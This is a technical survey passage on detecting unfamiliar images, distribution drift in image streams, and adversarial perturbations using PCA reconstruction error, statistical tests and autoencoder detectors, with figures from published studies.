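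Another test also suggests that RecOE's results depend on the outliers. Shen and colleagues used 100 categories of ImageNet-1K as familiar and 800 others as outliers. RecOE's AUROC was 80.8%, below the 85.8% of standard outlier exposure, which trains the network to give uncertain answers on outliers. RecOE still had the better FPR95, at 63.6% against 69.2%.

A version with only the familiar subspace still had an AUROC of 90.6%, so the second subspace contributes less than one might expect. Learning the two subspaces without retraining the network gave 88.2%, so much of the benefit comes from retraining.

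### Colour changes along retained directions

A detector that uses a network's features misses deviations along the retained principal components, just as one that uses pixels does. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this with real images in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*.

They trained networks to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using 25,266 photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether 40 detectors would flag photographs that contained ink or a chart. For a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, even though red ink resembles the reddish-brown lesions and black ink doesn't.

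Anthony and colleagues named the effect after a psychology experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. Most of the 40 detectors showed the effect. On the skin photographs, detectors that work on the network's features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the mark's colour differed from that of the lesions, compared with 1.5 points for detectors based mainly on the network's outputs.

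To check that colour was responsible, they digitally recoloured the charts and found the same pattern. They also added small grey squares to chest X-rays. For networks trained to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright on an X-ray, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect.

Several of the 40 detectors use reconstruction error, including two that rely on a flat subspace of the features. One, from Fang and colleagues' 2024 paper, applies PCA after normalising. The other, Residual, measures the part of the features outside a principal subspace. Anthony and colleagues tested both on photographs of pills and metal nuts with ink marks.

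| Detector | Pills, similar colour | Pills, different colour | Nuts, similar colour | Nuts, different colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA after normalising | 88.3% | 81.2% | 53.1% | 39.2% |
| Residual | 86.1% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 70.9% |

There were only 18 pills and 16 nuts with ink, so the individual figures are uncertain, but all four comparisons show a difference in the same direction. These results can't be compared with the ImageNet-1K figures because the images are medical and industrial, the table's figures come from a smaller network (ResNet18), and Anthony and colleagues report each detector at the settings that worked best for each kind of mark.

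To find the cause, they measured how well each principal component of the network's features separated marks of similar colour from marks of different colour. Components with more variance tended to separate them better, with a rank correlation of 0.47. If colour changes lie mostly along high-variance components, a reconstruction detector misses the changes because it retains those components, and a Mahalanobis detector gives them little weight because it divides by the large variance. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the correlation is moderate and comes from an early layer of one type of network.

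Training with random colour changes did not reliably help. For PCA after normalising, strong colour changes raised the AUROC on skin photographs for both kinds of ink, but the gap between the inks widened from about 6 points to about 10, and the network's accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Removing the five most colour-sensitive components from the features narrowed the gap for several detectors, but finding those components requires examples of the coloured marks. If the detector already retains the five components, removing them does not change the reconstruction error, because retained components contribute nothing to it.

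## Detecting a shift across a stream of images

The detectors described so far judge one image at a time. The operator of a vision system also needs to know whether the incoming images, as a group, still resemble the training data. If a hospital installs a new X-ray machine that produces slightly noisier images, each image may be well within the ordinary range even though the population has changed. Conversely, one picture of a dog among 10,000 faces is unfamiliar but barely affects any average. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the manual of a software library for checking image data, therefore treats the two problems separately and calls the group problem drift detection.

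### Why a group is easier to judge than one image

In the six-eigenvalue example with three components kept, the squared error of an ordinary input has a mean of 10 and a variance of 2 × 46 = 92, so its standard deviation is about 9.6. If a camera fault raises every squared error by 2, the increase for a single image is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the share of images above the alarm threshold of 29 rises from 5% to about 6%.

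The average of many errors varies much less. For 200 independent images, its standard deviation, known as the standard error, is

$$\frac{9.6}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.68,$$

so a rise of 2 is about three standard errors. A test for a higher average, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, would detect the fault in about 90% of such groups.

Consecutive video frames, however, are not independent. If every pair of errors in the group of 200 has a correlation of 0.05, this multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11. The standard error grows to 2.2, so a rise of 2 is less than one standard error. Frames taken several minutes apart therefore provide more information than the same number taken within a few seconds.

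### False alarms at a hospital's volume

Alarms on single images create a lot of work at high volume. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 image-analysis algorithms developed for its own radiology practice. The busiest one measures body composition and runs an average of 8,158 times a week, or about 1,165 times a day. If each run supplied one image to a detector with a 5% threshold, there would be about 58 false alarms a day. If one image in 1,000 were unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 50 would be correct, even if the detector caught every unfamiliar image. A 1% threshold would cut the false alarms to about 12 a day.

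An operator can also monitor the daily number of alarms. With 1,165 images a day, this number has a standard deviation of about 7, so more than 80 alarms in a day would suggest a shift. Counting alarms discards information, though. The camera fault would add about 15 alarms a day, or two standard deviations, but it would raise the day's average error by seven standard errors. In *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026) criticise an earlier method for losing information by reducing each reconstruction error to a yes or no.

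### Comparing two windows

Monitoring usually means comparing two sets of images, a reference window and a current window. The reference window contains ordinary images that were not used to fit the components, for the same reason that the single-image threshold comes from held-out images. The current window contains recent images, for example the last 200. The user projects both sets onto the same $k$ components and records each image's reconstruction error and $k$ weights.

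A two-sample test then gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both windows came from the same population. A p-value below a chosen level, such as 5%, counts as a shift. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of each window at or below every possible value and finds the largest gap. With 200 images in each window, a gap of about 14 percentage points is significant at the 5% level.

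This test responds to both rises and falls in the error, which matters because blur tends to lower it. If blur cuts every squared error in the example to a quarter, the average over 200 images drops from 10 to 2.5, a fall of 11 standard errors that a test on the group would easily detect.

Reconstruction errors cover only the discarded directions, so the user also needs to test the weights on the retained components. The standard approach in industrial process monitoring is similar. According to *PCA-Driven Adaptive Sensor Triage for Edge AI Inference* (2026), it combines the squared reconstruction error with Hotelling's $T^2$, the variance-scaled distance within the retained subspace.

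Testing 40 weights and the error separately requires 41 tests. If the tests were independent and each used a 5% level, at least one would give a false alarm in 88% of windows. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, giving about 0.12% for each. This keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%, but the gap needed for an alarm grows from 14 to 19 points. A user who expects most shifts to appear in the error could reserve half the total level for it, which would reduce its gap to 15 points.

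Separate tests can miss a change in how the weights vary together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all of them at once, using a similarity $k(a,b)$ such as the Gaussian one in kernel PCA:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}.$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within the reference window and within the current window, and the last contains the average similarity between the two windows. To get a p-value, the user pools the images, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the original split did.

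Reconstruction error can also reveal changes in how measurements vary together, as in the three-pixel example. NannyML's *Multivariate Drift Detection*, the manual of a monitoring library, describes using it this way. By default, the library keeps enough components to explain 65% of the variance and averages the error over each batch of data. It raises an alarm when that average is more than three standard deviations above or below its usual value.

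With very large windows, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. One DataEval test on an autoencoder's average reconstruction error avoids this by capping the window size at 75 images when it calculates the standard error. The average must then rise by about 0.19 standard deviations to trigger an alarm, however large the window. In the six-eigenvalue example, that would be a rise of 1.8, so the camera fault would be just large enough to trigger it. The test would miss the blur because it detects only rises.

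### Testing again and again

One test a day at a 5% level gives about 18 false alarms a year. The Bonferroni correction requires the number of tests in advance, but a monitor may run indefinitely. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos solve this by giving the $t$-th test a level of

$$\alpha_t = \frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2t^2}.$$

These levels add up to $\alpha$ over an unlimited number of tests, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 5%, the first test has a level of about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%. Each test uses all the data so far, so the growing sample helps offset the stricter levels. Pooling the data this way suits a stream that is unfamiliar from the start, but if a camera fails after a year, the earlier ordinary images dilute the evidence.

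The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better suited to a change partway through. It starts at zero and adds a score $s_t$ for each image, but never falls below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + s_t).$$

In the six-eigenvalue example, the score could be the squared error minus 11. It averages −1 on ordinary images, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After the camera fault it averages +1, so the sum climbs until it reaches an alarm threshold. A higher threshold lengthens both the average time between false alarms and the delay in detecting a real change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* favours CUSUM for small, gradual shifts, which window-based methods tend to detect less well.

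Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos use a different score, designed to respond to changes in both the mean and the variance of the error. If $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the squared error on ordinary data, and $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A^2$ are those after the change, the score's new average is

$$(\sigma_A^2-\sigma^2) + (\mu_A-\mu)^2,$$

less a small allowance that keeps the sum near zero on ordinary data. They warn that the method can miss shifts that lower the error. The blur in the example reduces the variance from 92 to 5.75 and the mean by 7.5, so the score averages 5.75 − 92 + 56.25 = −30, and the sum stays near zero.

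### Which shifts change the error

The error and the retained weights respond to different changes, so the table lists them separately.

| Change in the stream | Average reconstruction error | Retained weights |
|---|---|---|
| More sensor noise | Rises | Change very little |
| Blur | Usually falls | Usually change little |
| A new camera | Rises or falls, depending on noise and sharpness | Change if brightness or colour differs |
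| New kinds of object | Usually rises, but can fall for smooth images | Often change |
| Brightening along a retained component | Stays the same | Change |
| A different mix of known classes | Changes only if the classes have different errors | Change if the classes differ along the components |

A change in the mix of classes is difficult to detect from the reconstruction error because every image still belongs to a familiar class. If class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the stream and has an average squared error $E_c$, the overall average is $\sum_c \pi_c E_c$. When all the classes have the same average error, changing their shares does not change the overall average.

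*A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* followed an AI tool for chest X-rays in 12 US hospitals. The share of X-rays from patients with COVID-19 was 20.4% in one week of November 2020 and 4.8% between January and March 2021. Suppose the COVID-19 X-rays had an average squared error of 11 and the others 10, with the same standard deviation of 9.6 as before. The average across all X-rays would fall by only 0.16, and it would take about 34,000 images for that drop to equal three standard errors. If the two groups' averages were two standard deviations apart along a retained component, the average weight on that component would move by more than four standard errors over 200 images.

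### *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) published an early systematic comparison of methods for detecting shifts in groups of images, *Failing Loudly*. They altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adding noise to images, by rotating, shifting and enlarging them, by removing some images of one class, and by making adversarial changes. They varied the strength of the alterations and applied them to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. For each alteration, they tested whether between 10 and 10,000 new images differed from ordinary ones, at a 5% significance level.

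They first reduced each image to a shorter list of numbers, then applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with the Bonferroni correction. For PCA, these numbers were the image's weights on 32 components, which explained about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10. Another method used the class probabilities from a classifier trained on the ordinary images. The table shows the share of shifts that each method detected.

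| Numbers tested | 10 images | 200 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 41% | 54% | 72% |
| PCA weights | 11% | 41% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projection | 15% | 34% | 55% | 68% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 12% | 41% | 56% | 77% |
| Trained autoencoder | 18% | 43% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifier probabilities | 19% | 51% | 70% | 79% |

The classifier's probabilities did best at every sample size in the table. PCA was about average with 200 images but came last with 10,000. MMD tests on PCA weights gave similar results, with 40% at 200 images and 55% at 1,000.

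The PCA tests behind these results used only the retained weights, not the reconstruction error. Sensor noise affects the two very differently. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels adds 100 to the variance in every direction. If CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of about 60, the 32 retained components have an average variance of about 276,000, so the noise raises it by less than 0.04%. The 3,040 discarded directions have a total variance of about 2.2 million, and the noise adds 304,000, which raises the average squared error by about 14%. Even if the errors of ordinary images had a standard deviation as large as their mean, that increase would be two standard errors over 200 images and 14 over 10,000.

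Rabanser and colleagues found noise of this strength hard to detect even from the classifier's probabilities, which revealed it in 13% of tests with 200 images and 37% with 10,000. A test on the reconstruction error might well have done better. *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (2019) provides some general support for this, as its simulations showed that low-variance components are more sensitive on average.

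Removing images of one class was also hard to detect. Tests using the classifier's probabilities detected the removal 7% of the time with 200 images and 70% of the time with 10,000. Reconstruction error would probably not help much, for the reason given above.

### Monitoring X-rays, aerial images and road tests

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after the arrival of COVID-19 (*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, 2024). Their monitor combined an autoencoder's codes with a classifier's outputs and compared windows of images using MMD. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, while the classifier's AUROC for diagnosing disease stayed fairly stable. In another test, they increased the share of male patients. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1,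 but with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. A small clinic might need months to collect that many X-rays.

Much smaller windows are enough when every image changes. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including changes to brightness, noise, blur and rotation, and compared windows of 200 images using two public classifiers. MMD tests on 64 principal components of the classifiers' features detected 97% of the changes, while MMD tests on five of the classifiers' logits detected 52%. On unaltered images, both tests raised false alarms in only one or two of 30 windows per classifier.

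These tests also used retained weights instead of reconstruction error. When Badea and colleagues added a change that lay entirely outside the 64 components, the PCA test missed it in all six trials. Reconstruction error measures the part of the features that lies outside those components.

Windows have also worked better than single-image detectors on aerial photographs. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained a classifier on one collection and tested it on another with the same kinds of scene. Its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Six single-image detectors had AUROCs of 71–77% and FPR95s of 83–88%. Tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images generally detected the shift more often as the windows grew, and one test detected it consistently even with 16. These detection rates count only shifted windows,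 so they don't show how often each test would flag ordinary ones. Windows also delay detection, since a drone that takes one picture per second needs over a minute to fill a window of 64.

Unlike a p-value, a classifier's accuracy can measure the size of a shift. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to tell which of two sets a driving record came from. If the sets have the same distribution, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time on new records. It was right 53.3% of the time for different weeks in one region, and 66.5% for different regions in the same week. In a synthetic test, a small shift and a large one both had a p-value of 0.012, the lowest that the random splits could give, but the classifier's accuracies were 53.1% and 64.9%. The driving records contained positions and speeds instead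 of camera images, but the same measure works on PCA weights and reconstruction errors.

### Why an alarm doesn't show that accuracy has fallen

A classifier ignores many changes in its own features. Its last layer multiplies the feature vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant vector $b$ to produce the logits. If a change $\delta$ satisfies $W\delta = 0$, then

$$W(h+\delta)+b = Wh+b,$$

and every logit stays the same. Badea and colleagues added changes of this kind to the features of chest X-rays. The PCA test raised an alarm in all six trials, although the classifiers' outputs were identical apart from rounding error. The test on the logits raised none. Both original classifiers were weaker than the standard that the researchers had set in advance, but two stronger ones gave the same result.

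A test on reconstruction error has the same limitation, since a change in the discarded directions may or may not affect the logits. The test can also miss a drop in accuracy. If a manufacturer changes a product so that doctors or inspectors should now label the same images differently, accuracy falls, but the images and their reconstruction errors stay the same.

Badea and colleagues also tried to predict how much each of the 30 changes would harm the classifiers. They measured harm by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the true outcome (0 or 1). The movement in the average predicted probability was the best predictor, with a typical error of 0.007. Always guessing the average harm gave an error of 0.015, and the PCA measures did no better. For losses in AUROC, however, a PCA measure was the best predictor, and the average predicted probability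 did worse than guessing the average.

One way to reduce alarms on harmless shifts is to also require a drop in the model's confidence. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested this on models for tabular data, along with a shift in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A test for any difference raised no alarm on 50% of harmless shifts. Adding the confidence requirement increased this to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. The added requirement can't help when a model is confidently wrong.

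### What operators check next

The first step after an alarm is to look for a change in how the images are made or delivered. Badea and colleagues recommend checking the acquisition settings, preprocessing, data source, device mix, and routing. Lu and colleagues looked for the groups of records that differed most between weeks, and traced the differences to more U-turns on the test routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary road works.

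The cause of a detected shift may be harmless. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an alarm at Clalit Health Services, where a model used laboratory results to predict hospital admissions. Staff traced the alarm to a new test kit for a blood measurement that had little importance in the model. In other cases the system needs adjusting. A trial of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, reported in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found a shift that required a new decision threshold.

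A monitor that tests images cannot detect a fault that stops images from arriving. At the Mayo Clinic, Cook and colleagues found that two algorithms had stopped receiving images, one because someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan. A weekly count of the algorithms' runs revealed both problems.

If the cause of the shift doesn't show whether it is harmful, the operator compares the model's recent outputs with earlier ones, then obtains correct labels for some new images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that a classifier most confidently assigns to the new population. This is an efficient way to look for harm, but those images are not typical of the stream, so a random sample gives a fairer estimate of accuracy. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays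 that an AI has classed as normal.

The labelled sample must be large enough to detect a loss of accuracy that matters. With 200 labelled images and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a drop like the 14 points in the aerial photographs, but not a drop of 2 points. If accuracy has not fallen and the change is permanent, the operator can check that nobody has tampered with the recent images, then refit the components and the reference window on them.

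## Adversarial changes that make a classifier err

An adversarial change can be much harder to see than fog and still make a classifier label a dog as a truck. The change may raise the photograph's reconstruction error, because the altered image is no longer quite like the training images. If the detector works on pixels, though, the error can't rise by more than the length of the change, and an attacker who knows about the detector may be able to prevent any rise.

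### How far a small change can move the error

Suppose an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to an image $x$. The part of the altered image that the reconstruction leaves out is

$$(I-UU^{T})(x-\bar{x}) + (I-UU^{T})\delta,$$

and the reconstruction error is the length of this vector. Adding one vector to another changes its length by at most the length of the added vector, so

$$|e(x+\delta)-e(x)| \le \lVert (I-UU^{T})\delta\rVert \le \lVert\delta\rVert.$$

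The last step uses Pythagoras's theorem. The squared length of $\delta$ is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts inside and outside the retained subspace, so neither part can be longer than $\delta$.

Researchers often let each pixel value change by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is eight grey levels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the longest change within this limit has length

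$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74.$$

Whether an increase of 1.74 is large depends on how much the errors of ordinary images vary. With the figures assumed earlier for CIFAR-10 (a pixel standard deviation of 60 grey levels, and 32 components that hold 80% of the variance), the average squared error is about 34 on the new scale. Photographs vary widely in detail, so suppose that the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2. An alarm threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images is then about 8.8. A change of this size can't push an image with an average error past that threshold. Even if every change raised the error by the full 1.74, the detector would flag only about 22% of the altered images.

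An increase of the full 1.74 is also unrealistic, because the change would have to point in exactly the same direction as the part of the image that the reconstruction already leaves out. A change unrelated to that part is nearly at right angles to it, so their squared lengths add. An error of 5.5 then becomes $\sqrt{5.5^2+1.74^2}$, or about 5.8, and the AUROC is about 54%.

The detector is more likely to catch an adversarial change if it keeps more components, because ordinary images then have smaller reconstruction errors. The table assumes that the whole change lies in the discarded directions, at right angles to the existing error. The typical error is the root-mean-square error.

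| Variance kept | Typical error | Error after a change of length 1.74 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.8 | 6.1 | 4% |
| 95% | 2.9 | 3.4 | 16% |
| 99% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 67% |

Many attacks use much shorter changes. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with changes averaging only 0.17 in length. Changes that short can hardly affect the reconstruction error at any of these settings.

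### Traces in the low-variance components

The table is a reason to look only at the components with the least variance, where ordinary images barely differ. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) did this in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. They whitened each image's weights, dividing the weight on each component by the standard deviation along that component, and used the variance of the last few hundred or few thousand whitened weights as their score. For CIFAR-10, they used the components from the 2,500th onwards.

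This score is closely related to reconstruction error, since both measure the part of an image that lies along low-variance components. Reconstruction error sums the squared weights without rescaling them, so the largest discarded components dominate it. Whitening gives every component the same influence, which makes this score similar to a Mahalanobis distance over only the last components.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images had unusually large whitened weights on these components. For an attack that alters the image in a single large step, the AUROC was 100% on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet. For an attack that uses many small steps, it was 100% on MNIST, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

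In one of their MNIST results, every image from the single-step attack had a score more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for unaltered digits, which was suspiciously good. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect and traced it to the border of the images. MNIST's makers placed each digit in the middle of a larger black square, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 components consist mainly of these pixels and together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. Whitening divides by the tiny standard deviations of these components, so even a faint grey dot on the border produces an enormous score.

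The detector therefore relied on a peculiarity of MNIST images, their border. Any change to the border would set it off, even a harmless one, and an attacker could evade detection by leaving the border alone. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the analysis on CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images.

This seems to contradict the 92.8% and 100% that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported for CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that their changes were larger. Their single-step attack used a step of 10/255 per pixel value, so the change had a length of up to 2.2, about 13 times the average length of Carlini and Wagner's changes.

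A later study found the effect on CIFAR-10 again, with larger changes. Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022), in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, start from the variance along a single component. If a change of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is independent of the image, it can multiply the variance along component $i$ by at most

$$1+\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lambda_i},$$

so the smaller the eigenvalue, the more visible the change can be. The maximum applies only if the whole change lies along that component. A change of length 1.74 spread evenly over 3,072 components adds about 0.001 to each squared weight. That is ten times an eigenvalue of 0.0001, but negligible beside an eigenvalue of 1. A change of length 0.17 adds only about a hundredth as much.

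Cheng and colleagues combined the last 32 components with the curvature of the classifier's loss around the image. They compared this combination with a detector that used the first 32 components. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for several standard attacks on the classifier.

| Limit on the change | Attack | First 32 components | Last 32 components and curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel value | PGD | 50.1% | 100% |
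| Total length of 1 | Carlini–Wagner | 50.0% | 94.3% |
| Total length of 1 | DeepFool | 50.1% | 84.6% |
| A single pixel | OnePixel | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| 0.3 per pixel value | AutoAttack | 50.1% | 98.9% |

The leading components showed no trace of the attacks. The last 32 components, used without the curvature measure, gave an average AUROC of 88.5% over eight attacks, so low-variance components can help detect attacks on datasets other than MNIST. The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because a change of 0.3 is about 77 grey levels, and several older detectors also scored above 95% on changes that large.

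Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2019), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, looked for a similar trace without using a training set to compute the components. They applied PCA to the rows of each photograph separately, rebuilt the photograph from more and more components, and recorded how many it took for the classifier's prediction to stop changing. This number differed enough between natural and adversarial images for a second classifier to separate them with an average accuracy of 93%. However, the second classifier was trained on examples of attacks, and none of the attacks were designed to evade detection.

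Pooling many images does not necessarily help. Carlini and Wagner tested maximum mean discrepancy, the group comparison described earlier, on sets containing only adversarial images. It failed to distinguish 100 altered MNIST digits from natural ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images. The average reconstruction error would probably do no better on CIFAR-10. With the figures assumed above, changes of length 0.17 at right angles to the existing error would raise the average by about 0.003, which is less than the standard error of 0.02 over 10,000 images.

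### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of attacker. The weakest attacks the classifier without knowing that there is a detector. The second knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but not the resulting parameters. The strongest knows everything, including the parameters. The results of Hendrycks and Gimpel, Cheng and colleagues, and Jere and colleagues described so far all concern the weakest attacker.

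The parameters of a PCA detector are the mean, the retained components and the alarm threshold. An attacker who knows the components can keep a change inside the retained subspace. The reconstruction error then stays exactly the same, because no part of the change lies in the discarded directions. An input far from the training data can have zero error for the same reason. Such a change also does not alter the weights on the later components, so it does not affect a detector that whitens them.

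Carlini and Wagner found that small changes confined to the first $k$ components can fool a classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector did not flag the resulting adversarial images.

Confinement to the subspace does have a price, which is easiest to see for a linear classifier with weight vector $w$. The distance from an image to the boundary between two classes is inversely proportional to the length of $w$. Inside the subspace, only the part $U^Tw$ counts, so the distance grows by a factor of

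$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\lVert U^{T}w\rVert}.$$

If the subspace contains one-ninth of the squared length of $w$, the shortest successful change within it is three times as long as the shortest one overall. A detector can therefore force an attacker to make larger changes, which people may be more likely to notice. In practice the increase is smaller, because the attacker can still use the discarded directions as long as the error stays below the alarm threshold, and most ordinary images start well below it.

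Hendrycks and Gimpel had themselves tried to produce adversarial images with ordinary scores. They failed for every MNIST digit and for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images, and concluded that producing such images was difficult, though designers' failure to defeat their own detector is weak evidence that nobody else can. They also warned that future attacks might bypass their detectors completely, and this happened within a year.

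### Classifiers that see only the projection

One can also prevent the classifier from using the discarded directions, rather than check them for tampering. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, trained classifiers on images projected onto the first $k$ components. They reason that a linear classifier needs a large weight to use a low-variance component, so a small change along that component has a large effect on the output. Removing such components discards a little information but prevents the attacker from using the most effective directions.

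The test used a linear classifier for MNIST digits and adversarial changes of length 0.5. Without the projection, these changes fooled the classifier on 99% of the digits. With a projection onto 80 principal components, an attacker unaware of the projection succeeded on 2%, and one with full knowledge of it succeeded on about 20%. The projection reduced accuracy on unaltered digits only from 91.5% to 90.6%.

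The defence was much weaker when it kept more components. A 99% variance threshold keeps 331 components for MNIST. At that setting, an attacker unaware of the defence succeeded on 57% of the digits with changes of length 1, compared with 3.4% when 80 components were kept. A threshold that high retains many of the directions the defence is meant to remove.

The gains were smaller for a neural network with two hidden layers. With 40 components, an informed attacker's success rate fell from about 65% to 30% for changes of length 1, and from 90% to 64% for changes of length 1.5. Bhagoji and colleagues found only a marginal improvement for a convolutional network, the type that works best on images.

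Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions of the two-layer network, and the most robust kept 25 components. Fooling it took changes nearly three times as large as those needed to fool the version with all 784. But almost any ordinary convolutional network was more robust and more accurate, even without a defence. A convolutional network trained on projected images was no more robust than one trained on the originals.

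*The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that PCA reduced the robustness of time-series classifiers, by 44% with 18 features and by 61% with six.

Detecting shift by reconstruction error does not help against adversarial changes when the classifier receives the projected image. Any change to an image splits into a part inside the retained subspace and a part outside it. The projection removes the outside part before classification, and the reconstruction error depends only on that part. An attacker therefore has no reason to include an outside part, and a change without one can fool the classifier while leaving the error unchanged.

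### Traces in a network's hidden layers

The limit of 1.74 applies to detectors that work on pixels. A neural network can turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in its feature vector, and must do so for a faint alteration to change the label. The reconstruction error of the features can change by as much as the feature vector moves, so an attack could be easier to detect there.

In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) applied PCA to a late layer of a network trained on ImageNet, using 50,000 ordinary images and 4,000 adversarial ones. The first two components did not separate the two groups. On the last 1,000 to 1,500 components, the adversarial images had much more extreme values than the ordinary ones, with some values five or ten standard deviations from the mean. On the first 500 to 700, their values were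 less extreme, which resembles the shorter feature vectors of unfamiliar photographs. *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports a similar pattern in a hidden layer, where altered and original images agree on the leading components and diverge on the later ones.

Li and Li's classifier, trained on the last principal components, separated adversarial from unaltered images with more than 99% accuracy. They abandoned it because those components contribute almost nothing to the network's decision, so an attacker who knows about the detector can remove the trace of the attack from them and still change the label.

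Their final detector works on earlier layers. It summarises the outputs of each layer's filters, using PCA weights, extreme values and percentiles, and passes the image through a series of classifiers. On ImageNet, the first classifier caught 80% of the adversarial images with no false alarms. Carlini and Wagner tested the method on smaller images with a stronger attack, which was not designed to evade the detector. The first classifier caught 62% of adversarial MNIST digits with a 37% false-alarm rate, and 56% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images with a 40% false-alarm rate. False alarms accumulated along the series, and the full detector rejected 92% of ordinary MNIST digits and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the test on ImageNet, so the original result may still hold for the weaker attack.

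### Autoencoder detectors

Curved subspaces have also been popular. Hendrycks and Gimpel attached a decoder to an MNIST classifier and scored each digit by how much it differed from its reconstruction. The decoder received the classifier's logits and a code of ten numbers. If the classifier mistook an altered 4 for a 9, the decoder presumably drew something closer to a 9, which raised the error. The AUROC was 96.2%, again for an attacker unaware of the detector.

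*MagNet* (Meng, 2017) builds a defence from autoencoders trained on ordinary images. It rejects an image if its reconstruction error is above a threshold set on held-out images. It replaces each remaining image with its reconstruction before classification, to try to remove small adversarial changes. For CIFAR-10, it also rejects images whose class probabilities change too much when the autoencoder reconstructs them.

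When attackers did not know about the defence, MagNet either rejected or correctly labelled more than 99% of the altered MNIST digits for nine of ten attacks, and 92% for the tenth. On CIFAR-10, the figures ranged from 76% to 100%. These figures overstate what the detector achieves because they include images that it did not reject but that were labelled correctly. For one of the mildest MNIST attacks, the classifier correctly labelled 97% of the altered digits with no defence. MagNet also reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

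MagNet's worst result, 76%, was against many-step changes of length 0.25 to CIFAR-10 images. When Meng doubled the length to 0.5, the result rose to 83%, as one would expect of a detector that responds to the size of a change. Meng observes that the reconstruction step handles the smallest changes and the error threshold handles the largest, which leaves MagNet weaker against changes in between.

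Meng doesn't claim that MagNet resists an attacker who knows its parameters. In a test of the reconstruction step alone, such an attacker succeeded practically every time. Meng suggests training several autoencoders and choosing one at random for each use. In a test with eight, changes designed for one autoencoder always succeeded against it and failed about 92% of the time against each of the others. Since the attacker has a one-in-eight chance of guessing which autoencoder will be used, the changes failed about 81% of the time overall (seven-eighths of 92%).

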